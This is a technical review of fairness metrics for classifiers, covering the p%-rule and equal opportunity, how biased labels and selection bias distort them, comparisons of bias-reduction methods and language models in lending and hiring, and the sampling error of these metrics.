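Adding this criterion to the list doesn't solve the problem, because for every finite list there are two groups that satisfy it and still differ. For example, if the list has two criteria, we can divide the possible applicants into four types, start with two identical groups, and change the shares of the types in one of them. The shares must still add up to 100% and both criteria must still hold, which gives three linear equations for the four changes. Such a system always has a solution in which some of the shares change. The same argument works for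 criteria that concern only qualified people, such as equal TPRs, when applied to the qualified people in each group.

The theorem means that perfect scores on both the p%-rule and the DEO never prove fairness, and that adding more metrics wouldn't change this. Classifier C is an example, with its unequal FPRs and precision. But the theorem uses a very demanding standard. Groups count as equal only if their data have identical distributions, so a difference in commuting distance is a violation even if the employer never uses it. Smola and Smola accept that whether a difference matters for a decision depends on the application, so the criterion that the theorem guarantees will fail may not be one that matters.

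A short checklist can still be useful for a limited purpose. The theorem requires data that can take infinitely many values, whereas the true label and the prediction together have only four combinations. Three comparisons, such as those of the base rate, the selection rate and the TPR, are therefore enough to establish that two groups have identical confusion matrices, apart from group size. In the hiring example, the base rates differ, so the matrices can't match no matter what the employer does. The p%-rule and the DEO can only restrict how the matrices differ.

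Smola and Smola also selected the criteria that capture the most variation in the two groups' combined data, and calculated how much of the squared length of δ remained after the groups satisfied them. To bring the remainder down to 10%, they needed two criteria on COMPAS, 12 on Adult and 30 on the census data. A few criteria can thus account for most of the difference between two groups in some data sets. The p%-rule and the DEO were not among these criteria, so these results don't measure how much of the difference the two metrics would cover.

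## When the recorded labels are biased

Every calculation so far assumes the employer's records are correct. If the records are wrong about who is qualified, a classifier can have a measured DEO of 0 and still reject many qualified people in one group. Wrong labels can't distort the p%-rule this way because its calculation doesn't use labels.

Suppose the records are accurate for group 1 but list only 150 of group 0's 300 qualified applicants as qualified, because past managers underrated the rest. Classifier E predicts the recorded label for every applicant.

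| Classifier E | Group 1 | Group 0, by the records | Group 0, in truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified and selected | 500 | 150 | 150 |
| Qualified and rejected | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| Unqualified and selected | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unqualified and rejected | 500 | 850 | 700 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 15% | 15% |
| TPR | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Classifier E matches the recorded labels exactly, so its DEO measured against them is 0, but its true DEO is 0.50. Its p%-rule value is 15/50 = 30%, compared with 60% for a classifier that repeated accurate records. Classifier B, by contrast, has a perfect p%-rule value and a DEO of 0.35.

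The records could be correct despite the low p%-rule value. If only 150 people in group 0 were really qualified, classifier E would make the same decisions and have the same p%-rule value of 30%, but every decision would be correct. The employer's data would be the same whether the records were right or wrong, so no metric computed from that data could distinguish the two cases. The employer would need new information. If it had a more reliable way to assess people, it could use it on 50 applicants chosen at random from the 850 whom the records list as unqualified. It would find about nine qualified people if the records were wrong and none if they were right.

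Equal selection rates don't show that the records are right, either. If 800 people in group 0 were qualified and the records listed only 500 of them, a classifier that repeated the records would score 100% on the p%-rule and 0 on the measured DEO, but its true DEO would be 0.375.

### Label bias and selection bias

Zhang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of data bias. With label bias, the recorded label differs from the true one for reasons connected to the person's group. With selection bias, the data contain the wrong mixture of people, for example too few qualified members of the protected group.

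Two flip rates for each group describe the label bias. θ⁻ is the chance that the records list a qualified person as unqualified, and θ⁺ is the chance that they list an unqualified person as qualified. In the example, θ⁻ is 50% in group 0, and the other three rates are zero.

Selection bias enters through a number σ. If r is the true share of qualified people in the protected group, their share in the data before any flips is r/σ, so σ = 1 means no selection bias. Zhang and colleagues write ε for the share of qualified people whom the data don't show as qualified, for either reason, and derive

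θ⁻ = ε(σ − r)/(1 − r) + (1 − σ)/(1 − r).

Suppose 100 of group 0's 300 qualified applicants never enter the data, and the records list 50 of the other 200 as unqualified. The data then show 150 of the 300 as qualified, so ε is 50%. The share of qualified people before the flips is 200/900, which makes σ 1.35, and the formula gives a flip rate of 25%, or 50 out of 200. Label flips without any selection bias could also leave 150 people recorded as qualified, so this count alone can't separate label bias from selection bias.

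Selection bias can distort the p%-rule. If 150 qualified applicants from group 0 were missing from the data and all the remaining labels were correct, a perfect classifier would select 150 of the 850 group 0 applicants who remained. Its p%-rule value would be 35% on the data, but 60% among all applicants. An employer can avoid this error by computing the p%-rule on everyone who applies.

Biased labels also distort measured accuracy. If the employer replaced classifier E with one that selected all 300 qualified people in group 0, accuracy measured on the records would fall from 100% to 92.5%, while true accuracy would rise from 92.5% to 100%. Zhang and colleagues, following earlier work, argue that the trade-off between accuracy and fairness arises because researchers measure accuracy on biased data. This explains the trade-off only where the labels are wrong, because parity still lowers accuracy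 when the labels are correct and base rates differ.

### When the measured TPR misleads

Wrong labels do not always make the DEO wrong. Suppose that, among people with the same true label in a group, the flips have nothing to do with the classifier's decisions. Then

measured TPR = c·TPR + (1 − c)·FPR,

where c is the share of people recorded as qualified who really are. If the records only miss qualified people and never promote unqualified ones, c is 1 and the measured TPR is correct. For example, if the records missed a random half of group 0's qualified applicants, classifier A would select 120 of the 150 who remained, which is still 80%. Its measured FPR would be wrong, though, at 190 out of 850, or 22%, instead of 10%.

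Flips in the other direction do distort the TPR. *De-Biased Representation Learning for Fairness with Unreliable Labels* (2022), by the same team (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues), assumes that the records underrate members of the protected group and overrate members of the privileged one. Suppose the records are correct for group 0 but list a random 100 of group 1's 500 unqualified applicants as qualified. Classifier A selects 400 of group 1's 500 qualified applicants and 10 of the 100 wrongly listed as qualified, so the group's measured TPR is 410/600, or 68%. The measured DEO is 0.12, although the true DEO is 0, and the group that the records favour appears to be disadvantaged.

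*Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2020) gives an example of what can happen when a developer trains a classifier to equalize TPRs measured against the recorded labels. One group has 200 qualified people and accurate labels. The other has 300 qualified people, but a quarter of its labels are wrong, in both directions. Without the constraint, the classifier that best fits the recorded labels would select all the qualified people in the first group and 67% of those in the second. The most accurate classifier with equal measured TPRs has a measured TPR of 50% in each group, but its true TPRs are 50% in the first group and 67% in the second. The second group's true TPR is higher than its measured one because a quarter of the people recorded as qualified in that group are unqualified, and the classifier rejects them all. The constraint therefore halves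 the first group's true TPR without raising the second's.

In another example from Wang and colleagues, 70% of one group's unqualified people are recorded as qualified, while the other group's labels are accurate. The classifier with equal TPRs correctly classifies only half of the accurately labelled group. Wang and colleagues are wrong to call it the best classifier that meets the constraint, because selecting everyone also meets the constraint and fits the recorded labels better. Their main point still holds, because selecting everyone would also correctly classify only half of the accurately labelled group, compared with 100% without the constraint.

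Wang and colleagues propose correcting both the training loss and the fairness constraint for flipped labels. Only one of their two methods requires known flip rates. They also found that enforcing equal opportunity on noisy labels without a correction could produce classifiers that cannot tell positive cases from negative ones.

Classifier E violates the formula's assumption because its decisions match the flips perfectly. This could happen if the managers had underrated everyone from certain schools and the classifier had learned to reject people from those schools. Knowing the flip rate would not help much. If an auditor knew that the records missed half of group 0's qualified applicants and assumed that the misses were random, they would double the 150 selected people recorded as qualified and conclude that the classifier had selected 300 qualified people. It selected only 150 people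 in total, so the auditor could at least tell that the misses were not random.

The most dangerous label bias for the DEO is therefore the kind a classifier can learn to predict person by person. Random flips also do harm, but in a different way. Suppose each applicant in group 0 has a 90% chance of being qualified, but the records miss half of the qualified applicants in that group. The estimated chance is then 45%, so a classifier that selects people above 50% and can tell who is in group 0 will reject the whole group. The group's TPR falls to zero, and this harm shows up in the measured DEO.

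### Biased labels in trained models

Ceccon and colleagues tested the effect of label bias on five tabular data sets and two sets of medical images, which gave eight combinations of data set and protected attribute. In each case, the positive label was the more desirable outcome for the person. As in their tests with missing examples, they altered only the training and validation data, so they could measure the gaps against the original labels. To create label bias, they changed 0%, 20%, 80% or 100% of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative. They trained every model ten times.

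They also measured proxies, meaning features that reveal a person's group, by the probability that a model trained to predict the group ranks a random member above a random non-member. A score of 0.5 means random guessing and 1 means perfect ranking. The table shows the average gaps, in percentage points, for logistic regression on the tabular data and neural networks on the images.

| Data and protected attribute | Proxy strength | TPR gap, no flips | TPR gap, all flipped | Selection gap, no flips | Selection gap, all flipped |
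|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, sex | 1.00 | 1 | 48 | 0 | 10 |
| Adult income, marital status | 0.99 | 36 | 63 | 37 | 40 |
| Community crime, race | 0.98 | 33 | 67 | 62 | 70 |
| Adult income, sex | 0.93 | 8 | 55 | 18 | 25 |
| Skin images, skin type | 0.89 | 9 | 28 | 15 | 23 |
| German credit, age | 0.79 | 7 | 25 | 6 | 27 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.69 | 17 | 15 | 26 | 12 |
| US employment, race | 0.68 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 9 |

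Smaller amounts of label bias also widened the TPR gap between men and women. Flipping 20% of the positive labels raised it from 8 to 21 points on the Adult data and from 1 to 9 points on the chest X-rays. The selection gaps rose by only about two points each.

The selection gap changes less on the Adult data partly because few women there have positive labels. Only 11% of women earn more than $50,000, so when their TPR fell from 53% to 5%, the share of all women whom the model correctly selected fell from 6% to 0.6%. This tenfold drop can add only about five points to the difference in selection rates. Ceccon and colleagues did not report ratios, which would have shown the change much more clearly.

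Proxies explain much of the variation between data sets. A model that can infer who is in the disadvantaged group can lower the scores of that group alone, while a model that can't lowers everyone's. On COMPAS, where the favourable label is not reoffending, flipping all the Black defendants' positive labels cut their TPR from 68% to 7%, but the white defendants' TPR also fell, from 85% to 22%. Both gaps in the table shrank, although the model became much worse for both groups. A support vector classifier, another standard method, stopped predicting the favourable outcome for anyone, so both gaps were zero.

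Eight combinations are too few to establish the effect of proxies, but Ceccon and colleagues also removed the features most correlated with the protected attribute. As they removed more of them, label bias had less effect on the TPR gap, particularly on the Adult data.

Underrepresentation mattered much less, as their results on TPR gaps had suggested. Removing 80% of the disadvantaged group from the training data changed the selection gap by at most four points in these models. This does not test selection bias as Zhang and colleagues use the term, because Ceccon and colleagues removed group members regardless of their labels, rather than mainly the qualified ones.

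They also report that with 20% of the labels flipped, it can be better to leave the disadvantaged group out of the training data. The TPR gap was smaller without the group in six of the eight combinations, but the difference exceeded its standard deviation in only one, which is weak evidence for such a drastic step.

Ceccon and colleagues warn that label bias is likely to go unnoticed when the test data have the same bias as the training data. Whether this applies to the TPR gap depends on the kind of bias. They flipped labels at random and only from positive to negative, so by the formula above, a test set with the same flips would give roughly the right TPRs as long as some positive labels remained. The warning matters most for classifier E.

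Ceccon and colleagues propose a "data bias profile" that measures underrepresentation, label bias and proxies without needing clean data. The label-bias measure is how much worse a model ranks positive cases above negative ones for the disadvantaged group. It rose with the number of flipped labels on almost every data set, although barely on COMPAS. But it would be zero for classifier E, which separates the recorded labels perfectly in both groups. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to distinguish biased data from accurate data about groups that really differ.

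### What each metric assumes about the records

An auditor can't tell from the data whether the labels are right, so the weight given to each metric depends partly on an assumption. Zafar and colleagues consider the p%-rule well suited to cases in which past decisions were biased against a group, because proportional outcomes may help correct the bias. When it is possible to tell whether past decisions were right, they consider the rule a "rather misleading notion of fairness", since the true labels can explain a difference in selection rates, and they prefer to compare error rates. They also assume that biased labels still contain some information about the true ones, because otherwise there would be nothing to learn.

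Equal opportunity is useful only if the target measures the right thing, which can be hard to ensure. The results of Hardt and colleagues' credit study depended on how they defined default. Ceccon and colleagues advise developers to look for several possible target labels and choose among them with help from people who know the field.

In *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, Yeom and Tschantz (2018) separate the quality that matters for a decision, which they call the construct, from the label that stands in for it. In sentencing, the construct is whether a defendant will commit another crime, and the label is usually whether the police arrest the defendant again. A model amplifies disparity if the gap between groups is larger in its decisions than in the construct.

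They then compare two assumptions from earlier work by Sorelle Friedler and colleagues. Under "We're All Equal", the groups don't differ in the construct, so any difference in the labels is an error. Under "What You See Is What You Get", the labels are correct.

Yeom and Tschantz prove that demographic parity always prevents amplification, and that a perfect model satisfies it if the groups' true base rates are equal. If those rates differ by d, parity limits average accuracy across the two groups to 1 − d/2. With true base rates of 50% and 30%, that limit is 90%. They also prove that when the labels are correct, equalized odds prevents amplification and a perfect model satisfies it, but when the labels are incorrect, it allows amplification. For example, Classifier E satisfies equalized odds on the recorded labels, but its selection rates differ by 35 percentage points while the true base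 rates differ by 20.

The second result does not hold for the DEO. Even with correct labels, a classifier that selects everyone in group 1 and only the qualified people in group 0 has a DEO of 0, but the groups' selection rates differ by 70 percentage points.

Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly, so Yeom and Tschantz add a number α, the fraction of the recorded gap that is real. In the example, the recorded gap is 35 points and the true gap is 20, so α is 4/7 and their test allows a gap in selection rates of up to 20 points. An auditor who sets α to 0 requires parity and gives up at least 10% of accuracy, while one who sets it to 1 accepts classifier E. The test makes disagreements about the records easier to state but can't resolve them, because calculating α requires knowing the true labels.

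### Whether accurate records settle the matter

Even with accurate records, a perfect classifier scores only 60% on the p%-rule. Some philosophers and computer scientists argue that this can be unfair too. In *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021) distinguish measurement bias, which makes people's abilities look different from what they are, from "life's bias", which gives people with the same potential at birth different abilities. In one of their examples, women have a worse record of repaying loans than men. The difference is measurement bias if lenders were more lenient with men who paid late, and life's bias if women are more often single parents, which makes repayment harder.

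When the labels are accurate, the DEO doesn't measure bias in people's life circumstances, because it compares only qualified people and those held back by that bias are not qualified. Suppose group 0 has fewer qualified applicants because its members had to take odd jobs instead of unpaid internships. The moral argument for parity is that people should not lose a job because of such circumstances, since they are no more responsible for them than for an unfair assessment.

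Hertweck and colleagues note that whether an inequality is unjust depends on a theory of justice. Some views count inequalities as fair if they result from people's choices, or from some parents reading bedtime stories to their children while others don't. So they consider a narrower rule, under which parity is right if and only if the groups have equal potential and either measurement bias or unjust life's bias has made them look different. They reject this rule too, giving one counterexample to the "if" and another to the "only if".

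In the first example, discrimination forces mothers in one group to live near polluting factories, so their children more often develop a severe congenital disorder. A treatment during pregnancy cures it but causes migraines, and doctors can predict perfectly who needs it. Treating both groups at the same rate would mean withholding the cure from some who need it or treating some who don't. Parity would benefit no one despite the injustice, so injustice isn't always a reason for parity. But the example is a poor guide to hiring, where unqualified applicants usually want the job. Hertweck and colleagues reply that the favourable decision can harm people in other settings too, such as students admitted to a university course that is too hard for them.

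In the second example, rescue drones search for people after a flood. One group lives mostly in the dense city and the other in the suburbs, only because people slightly prefer neighbours from their own group. A system that maximizes lives saved sends most drones to the city, where people are ten times as likely to survive as people in the suburbs. Hertweck and colleagues argue that everyone has an equal claim to rescue, so the system should move toward equal chances even though no one has suffered an injustice. They admit that this example is less decisive than the first, and they would balance parity against the number of lives saved instead of enforcing it fully.

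## What experiments reporting both metrics have found

Researchers who report both a selection-rate metric and a true-positive-rate metric often find that a different method performs best on each, mostly on data where base rates differ widely between groups. Some classifiers have scored well on both metrics while predicting poorly. On small test sets, sampling error is larger than most of the differences between methods.

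### Zhang and colleagues' experiments

Zhang and colleagues used the two metrics to evaluate B-FARL, their loss function for training on biased data. It extends peer loss, an earlier technique for learning from wrong labels. Peer loss takes the loss on each person's own label and subtracts the loss from pairing one person's prediction with another person's label. A classifier that always predicts the more common recorded label fits these mismatched pairs as well as the real ones, so the subtraction removes any advantage of predicting that way. B-FARL weights the two groups separately and learns the weights during training. It also penalizes the difference between the groups' average losses, so it doesn't target the p%-rule or the DEO directly.

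Nobody knows the fair labels for real data, so Zhang and colleagues treated the original labels as correct and added bias to the training data only. The DEO they measured on the test data is the true DEO if the original labels are correct.

| Data | Prediction | Records | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | 30,717 | 10,067 women, 20,650 men |
| German Credit | Good or poor credit risk | 900 | 278 women, 622 men |
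| COMPAS | Rearrest | 6,492 | 3,325 Black and 3,167 white defendants |

The paper's text names men as the protected group in German Credit, but its table of data sets lists women first, so it is unclear which group's labels the experiment made worse.

In each of ten runs, they randomly split the data into 90% for training and 10% for testing, trained a small neural network, and measured the DEO, the p%-rule value and the weighted macro F1 score. They compared B-FARL with two methods that impose fairness constraints, one from Donini and colleagues and one from Rezaei and colleagues (2020). They also tested two methods for handling wrong labels, Group Peer Loss from Wang and colleagues and CORES², which sets aside training examples whose labels look wrong. The baselines were ordinary networks trained on the clean data and on the biased data.

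The first experiment varied the average label flip rate from 10% to 50% and kept the amount of selection bias fixed. B-FARL generally had the highest F1. The two constrained methods had better fairness scores overall but lower F1, and both scores got worse as more labels were flipped. On Adult, Group Peer Loss had a slightly higher p%-rule value than B-FARL but also a higher DEO, so the better method depended on the metric. Results at the top of the range are hard to interpret because, when the flip rates average 50%, the recorded labels in at least one group either carry no information about the true labels or are negatively correlated with them.

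The second experiment varied the selection bias. In the data, 25% of the labels were wrong in the direction that hurt the protected group or helped the other group, and 5% were wrong in the opposite direction. On Adult, B-FARL did best on all three measures. On COMPAS and German Credit, it had the highest F1, but the two constrained methods had the highest p%-rule values. Rezaei and colleagues' method also had the lowest DEO and the lowest F1, so choosing by the two fairness metrics alone would probably have ranked the worst predictor first. Zhang and colleagues conclude that B-FARL had the lowest fairness violation of all the methods, but their results on these two data sets contradict this.

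They also simulated ten clean datasets of 2,000 people each. About 10% of the people were in one group, and the true label did not depend on the group. The table gives means and standard deviations in percent.

| Method | F1 | DEO | p%-rule value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 98.52 ± 1.28 | 0.62 ± 0.61 | 95.10 ± 4.14 |
| B-FARL | 98.51 ± 1.60 | 0.71 ± 0.73 | 95.39 ± 3.80 |
| Donini and colleagues | 98.22 ± 0.85 | 0.79 ± 0.34 | 94.26 ± 3.06 |
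| Rezaei and colleagues | 94.93 ± 0.89 | 0.46 ± 0.40 | 95.88 ± 4.32 |
| CORES² | 94.86 ± 2.23 | 0.87 ± 0.47 | 95.05 ± 4.13 |
| Group Peer Loss | 98.95 ± 0.66 | 1.06 ± 0.77 | 94.41 ± 4.47 |

Rezaei and colleagues' method again has the best score on both fairness metrics, although its F1 is more than three points below B-FARL's. Zhang and colleagues call its F1 the lowest, but CORES² has a slightly lower one.

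The p%-rule column mostly reflects chance. If about half of the 2,000 people were qualified and a perfect classifier selected exactly those people, random differences between a group of 200 and a group of 1,800 would give an average p%-rule of about 95%, with a standard deviation of about four points. Every method in the table is close to that. The DEOs are all within about half a percentage point of each other, so only F1 clearly separates the methods.

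In a further test on COMPAS, Zhang and colleagues varied the strength of B-FARL's penalty. As they raised it from about 0.2 to 0.95, both F1 and the p%-rule value increased. Beyond that, the p%-rule value kept rising while F1 fell, which they attribute to the fairness term starting to dominate. The DEO should be most useful here, but they recorded only F1 and the p%-rule value, so the results don't show whether the extra parity harmed qualified people in one group. In their 2022 paper on unreliable labels, Zhang and colleagues measured only the gap in selection rates and mentioned the DEO and the p%-rule as alternatives.

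### How often the best method depends on the metric

Most later studies report the gap in selection rates instead of their ratio, alongside the TPR gap, which is another name for the DEO. An exception is *Metrics and methods for a systematic comparison of fairness-aware machine learning algorithms* (Jones, Hickey and colleagues, 2020), which computed the p%-rule itself. It compared 28 modelling pipelines, including seven classifiers without fairness training.

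Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, trained neural networks with five fairness penalties and averaged the results over ten splits of the data. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, compared eight classical methods for reducing bias with eight ways of prompting a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to make the same predictions. They averaged the results of the classical methods over four kinds of model, and took their tasks from Adult, COMPAS and a set of 30,000 credit records.

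The table counts the tasks in which the method with the best selection-rate score did not have the best TPR score. Each task is a combination of data set and protected attribute.

| Study | Methods | Tasks | Different winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Seven ordinary classifiers | 8 | 2 |
| Liu and colleagues | Five fairness penalties | 6 | 4 |
| Li and colleagues | Eight classical methods | 6 | 3 |
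| Li and colleagues | Eight prompting methods | 6 | 1 |

The winners differ in 10 of 26 tasks. This is a rough indication rather than an estimate for new data, because the tasks overlap: three of the four rows use COMPAS and all of them use Adult. The winners differ in eight of the ten tasks on income data but only two of the other 16, and in none of the six COMPAS tasks among those 16.

In Li and colleagues' experiments on Adult by sex, the two methods with the smallest selection gaps of the eight also had the largest TPR gaps. Ordinary classifiers had a selection gap of 18.1 points and a TPR gap of 9.6. A method that changes decisions near the threshold cut the selection gap to 3.6 points but raised the TPR gap to 15.7. Adversarial training, which penalizes predictions that reveal a person's sex, cut the selection gap to 4.8 points but raised the TPR gap to 21.8. Across both Adult tasks,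 by sex and by race, 36 of the 55 untied pairs of classical methods ranked in opposite orders on the two metrics, compared with only 6 of 55 on COMPAS.

Base rates explain much of this. About 31% of men and 11% of women in Adult earn more than $50,000, so a method that closes the selection gap has to select many more women or fewer men, which pushes women's TPR past men's. On COMPAS by race, ordinary classifiers had a selection gap of 28.7 points and a TPR gap of 23.6 points. Most of the disparity therefore came from unequal treatment of people with the same label, and closing one gap tends to close the other.

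Liu and colleagues found the same pattern. A penalty on the difference between men's and women's average scores cut the selection gap on Adult from 16.5 points to 1.3 but raised the TPR gap from 8.4 to about 20. Three of the other penalties also widened the TPR gap between men and women on both Adult and census income data. The fifth penalty, which compares the groups' full score distributions instead of their averages, reduced both gaps on Adult to between two and three points and had the smallest TPR gap in all six tasks.

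Because that model was constrained on both selection rates and true positive rates, it must have selected a larger share of low-earning women than of low-earning men. Its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 83.3%.

Jones and colleagues found the combination that Zhang and colleagues wanted to detect, a high p%-rule value with a high DEO. They looked for the most accurate model with a p%-rule value above 80% when each model selected about 20% of people. On Adult by sex, this was one of Zafar and colleagues' classifiers, with a p%-rule value of 92% and a DEO of 0.32. The high DEO probably comes from the selection rate rather than the parity shortcut. Even a classifier with access to everyone's income would have a DEO of about 0.35 if it selected 20% of each group, because it could select every high-earning woman but at most 65% of the high-earning men.

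They also found that a low DEO was easier to achieve than a high p%-rule value. Ordinary classifiers usually had a DEO of about 0.1 or less but almost never reached 80% on the p%-rule. They note that DEO has no customary threshold. A developer who applied the same 80% standard to both metrics, allowing a DEO of up to 0.2, would pass most models on DEO and fail them on the p%-rule.

Combining the metrics into one score hides these conflicts. *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (2025) ranks several bias-reduction techniques by a score that merges the selection gap and the TPR gap. A demographic-parity constraint ranked first on fairness in 31 of 32 scenarios but never on predictive performance. The merged score doesn't show whether the constraint ranked first on fairness because of its selection rates, its TPRs or both.

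A small gap also doesn't show which groups gained and which lost. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested eight bias-reduction methods on five data sets and measured each group's selection rate and TPR separately. In the 32 tasks with one protected attribute, they counted how often each method had a statistically large effect. The ranges run from the method with the fewest such effects to the one with the most.

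| Large effect | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Disadvantaged group's selection rate rises | 37.5% to 84.4% |
| Disadvantaged group's TPR rises | 21.9% to 87.5% |
| Advantaged group's selection rate falls | 31.3% to 62.5% |
| Advantaged group's TPR falls | 25.0% to 62.5% |

Earlier studies of image and text models had found that fairness methods mostly made the advantaged group worse off without helping the disadvantaged group. On tabular data, the disadvantaged group usually gained something. Chen and colleagues then applied the best method only to the disadvantaged group. This kept that group's gains without lowering the advantaged group's rates, and the overall selection rate rose by only 0.01 on average. An employer with a fixed number of jobs could not do this, because each additional person selected would have to replace someone else.

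### Language models in credit and hiring

In Li and colleagues' experiments, the prompted language model did worse than the classical methods on both metrics. On average, the classical methods had a 48% smaller selection gap and a 60% smaller TPR gap, and their accuracy was 11% higher in relative terms. The worst case was COMPAS by race, where GPT-4o-mini with no examples in its prompt had a selection gap of 61 points, a TPR gap of 78 points and an accuracy of 64%.

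Four stronger models, including GPT-5, also did worse than the classical methods on Adult. Li and colleagues found that training language models on the full data, instead of showing them 16 examples, helped considerably but gave no significant fairness advantage over the classical methods. Newer models may do better.

Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025), in *Accept or Deny*, gave ten open-weight language models loan applications from Germany, Ghana and the United States and compared the results for men and women. Without examples, the models often approved everyone or rejected everyone, and none beat a simple logistic regression when the application was in the default text format. In 9 of the 30 combinations of model and country, both gaps were zero to two decimal places. One model, LLaMA-3-8B, scored zero on both in all three countries. Baselines that approve everyone or reject everyone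 also scored zero on both, so a perfect result here is more likely to mean that a model gave nearly all applicants the same decision than that it assessed them fairly.

Other models had small selection gaps and large TPR gaps. On the US data, for example, Gemma-2-27b-it had a selection gap of 4 points and a TPR gap of 17. Azime and colleagues' figures should be treated with some caution, though, because their table may contain an error. Their random baseline has a TPR gap of 38 points on the German data, which is about four standard errors from zero for a test set of 200 people, too large to be plausibly explained by chance.

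Studies of hiring tools tend to use the four-fifths rule. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compares language models with a dedicated matching tool on about 10,000 records. It counts a candidate as selected if their score is above the median. It also reports accuracy measures, which require true labels, so it could have compared true positive rates on the same data.

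The choice of metric matters less when true labels are distributed the same way in each group. *Addressing Bias in LLMs* (2025), a study of recruitment, describes both equal opportunity and the four-fifths rule. It justifies using the ratio of selection rates on the grounds that the true scores in its data are balanced between men and women.

In lending, *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) lists the selection gap, the ratio, and the gaps in TPR, FPR and precision for each model. Removing the loan's purpose from the inputs improved fairness most but made the predictions noticeably worse.

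### Sampling error

Many of these differences between methods are too small to interpret because the test sets are small. The clearest case is German Credit, where a 10% test set drawn from Zhang and colleagues' 900 records has 90 people, about 28 of them women. Other papers report 1,000 records, so the 900 may be only the training portion, but a test set of 100 would have only three more women.

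Only people with good credit count toward the TPR. Jones and colleagues report that 70% of the people in the data have good credit and that the rates for men and women differ by seven points. If women have the lower rate, the test set contains about 18 women and 45 men with good credit. Suppose a classifier makes these decisions:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Good credit and selected | 15 of 18 | 38 of 45 |
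| Poor credit and selected | 5 of 10 | 8 of 17 |
| TPR | 83.3% | 84.4% |
| Selection rate | 71.4% | 74.2% |

The DEO of 0.01 and the p%-rule value of 96% look excellent, but each decision about one of the 18 women changes women's TPR by 5.6 points and their selection rate by 3.6 points. Rejecting one more of them would raise the DEO to 0.07.

To calculate a confidence interval for the DEO, write M₀ and M₁ for the numbers of qualified people in the two groups. The standard error of the TPR gap is

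√[TPR₀(1 − TPR₀)/M₀ + TPR₁(1 − TPR₁)/M₁],

which is 10.3 points here. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the men's TPR could be anywhere from 19 points below the women's to 21 points above it. The true DEO could therefore be anything from 0 to about 0.21.

For a ratio, the usual approach is to calculate the interval on a logarithmic scale. With n₀ and n₁ people in the groups, the standard error of the logarithm of s₀/s₁ is

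√[(1 − s₀)/(n₀s₀) + (1 − s₁)/(n₁s₁)],

which is 0.141. The women's selection rate could be anywhere from 73% to 127% of the men's. Since the p%-rule takes the smaller ratio, its interval runs from 73% to 100%, and the test can't show whether the classifier passes the 80% threshold. Both intervals are approximate with so few people.

Taking the absolute value biases the DEO upward. Even if the classifier treated men and women identically, chance would produce some gap in every test set, and the DEO counts gaps in either direction as positive. On test sets like this one, the DEO would average about 0.08, and the p%-rule value would average about 90% instead of 100% because it always takes the smaller ratio.

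Averaging over ten random splits, as Zhang and colleagues did, makes the result steadier but doesn't remove this bias or add information beyond the 900 people in the data. Even if a classifier could be tested on all 900, the 95% margin for the TPR gap would be more than six points in each direction. Reducing the margin to two points would take a test set of about 9,000 people with the same mixture.

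The DEO is computed only on people with the positive outcome. Most people in German Credit have good credit, so the DEO there is about as noisy as the gap in selection rates. On Adult, the DEO is much noisier because a 10% test set has about 1,000 women, but only about 110 of them earn more than $50,000. With TPRs of 53% for women and 61% for men, the margin of error for the TPR gap is about ten percentage points. With selection rates of 8% and 26%, the margin of error for the selection gap is only about 2.5 points.

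The TPR gap varied more than the selection gap in four of Liu and colleagues' six tasks. For their ordinary network on Adult by sex, the standard deviation across ten splits was 3.2 points for the TPR gap and 0.9 for the selection gap. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024) examines how data preparation choices affect comparisons between models. It found that rankings by the selection gap were more stable than those by the difference in equalized odds, which includes the TPR.

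Earlier studies that reported language models to be fairly unbiased had used test sets with equal numbers of people for each combination of group and label. When Li and colleagues replaced such sets with random samples of 512 people from Adult, the average selection gap rose by 138% and the average TPR gap by 50%. The larger selection gap is expected because a balanced test set gives both groups the same base rate. Sampling error may also explain part of the increases.

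The rise in the TPR gap needs a different explanation. A balanced set of 512 has 128 high-earning women, while a random one has about 18. If the true TPR were 60% for both sexes, chance alone would produce an average gap of about five points in the balanced set and ten in the random one.
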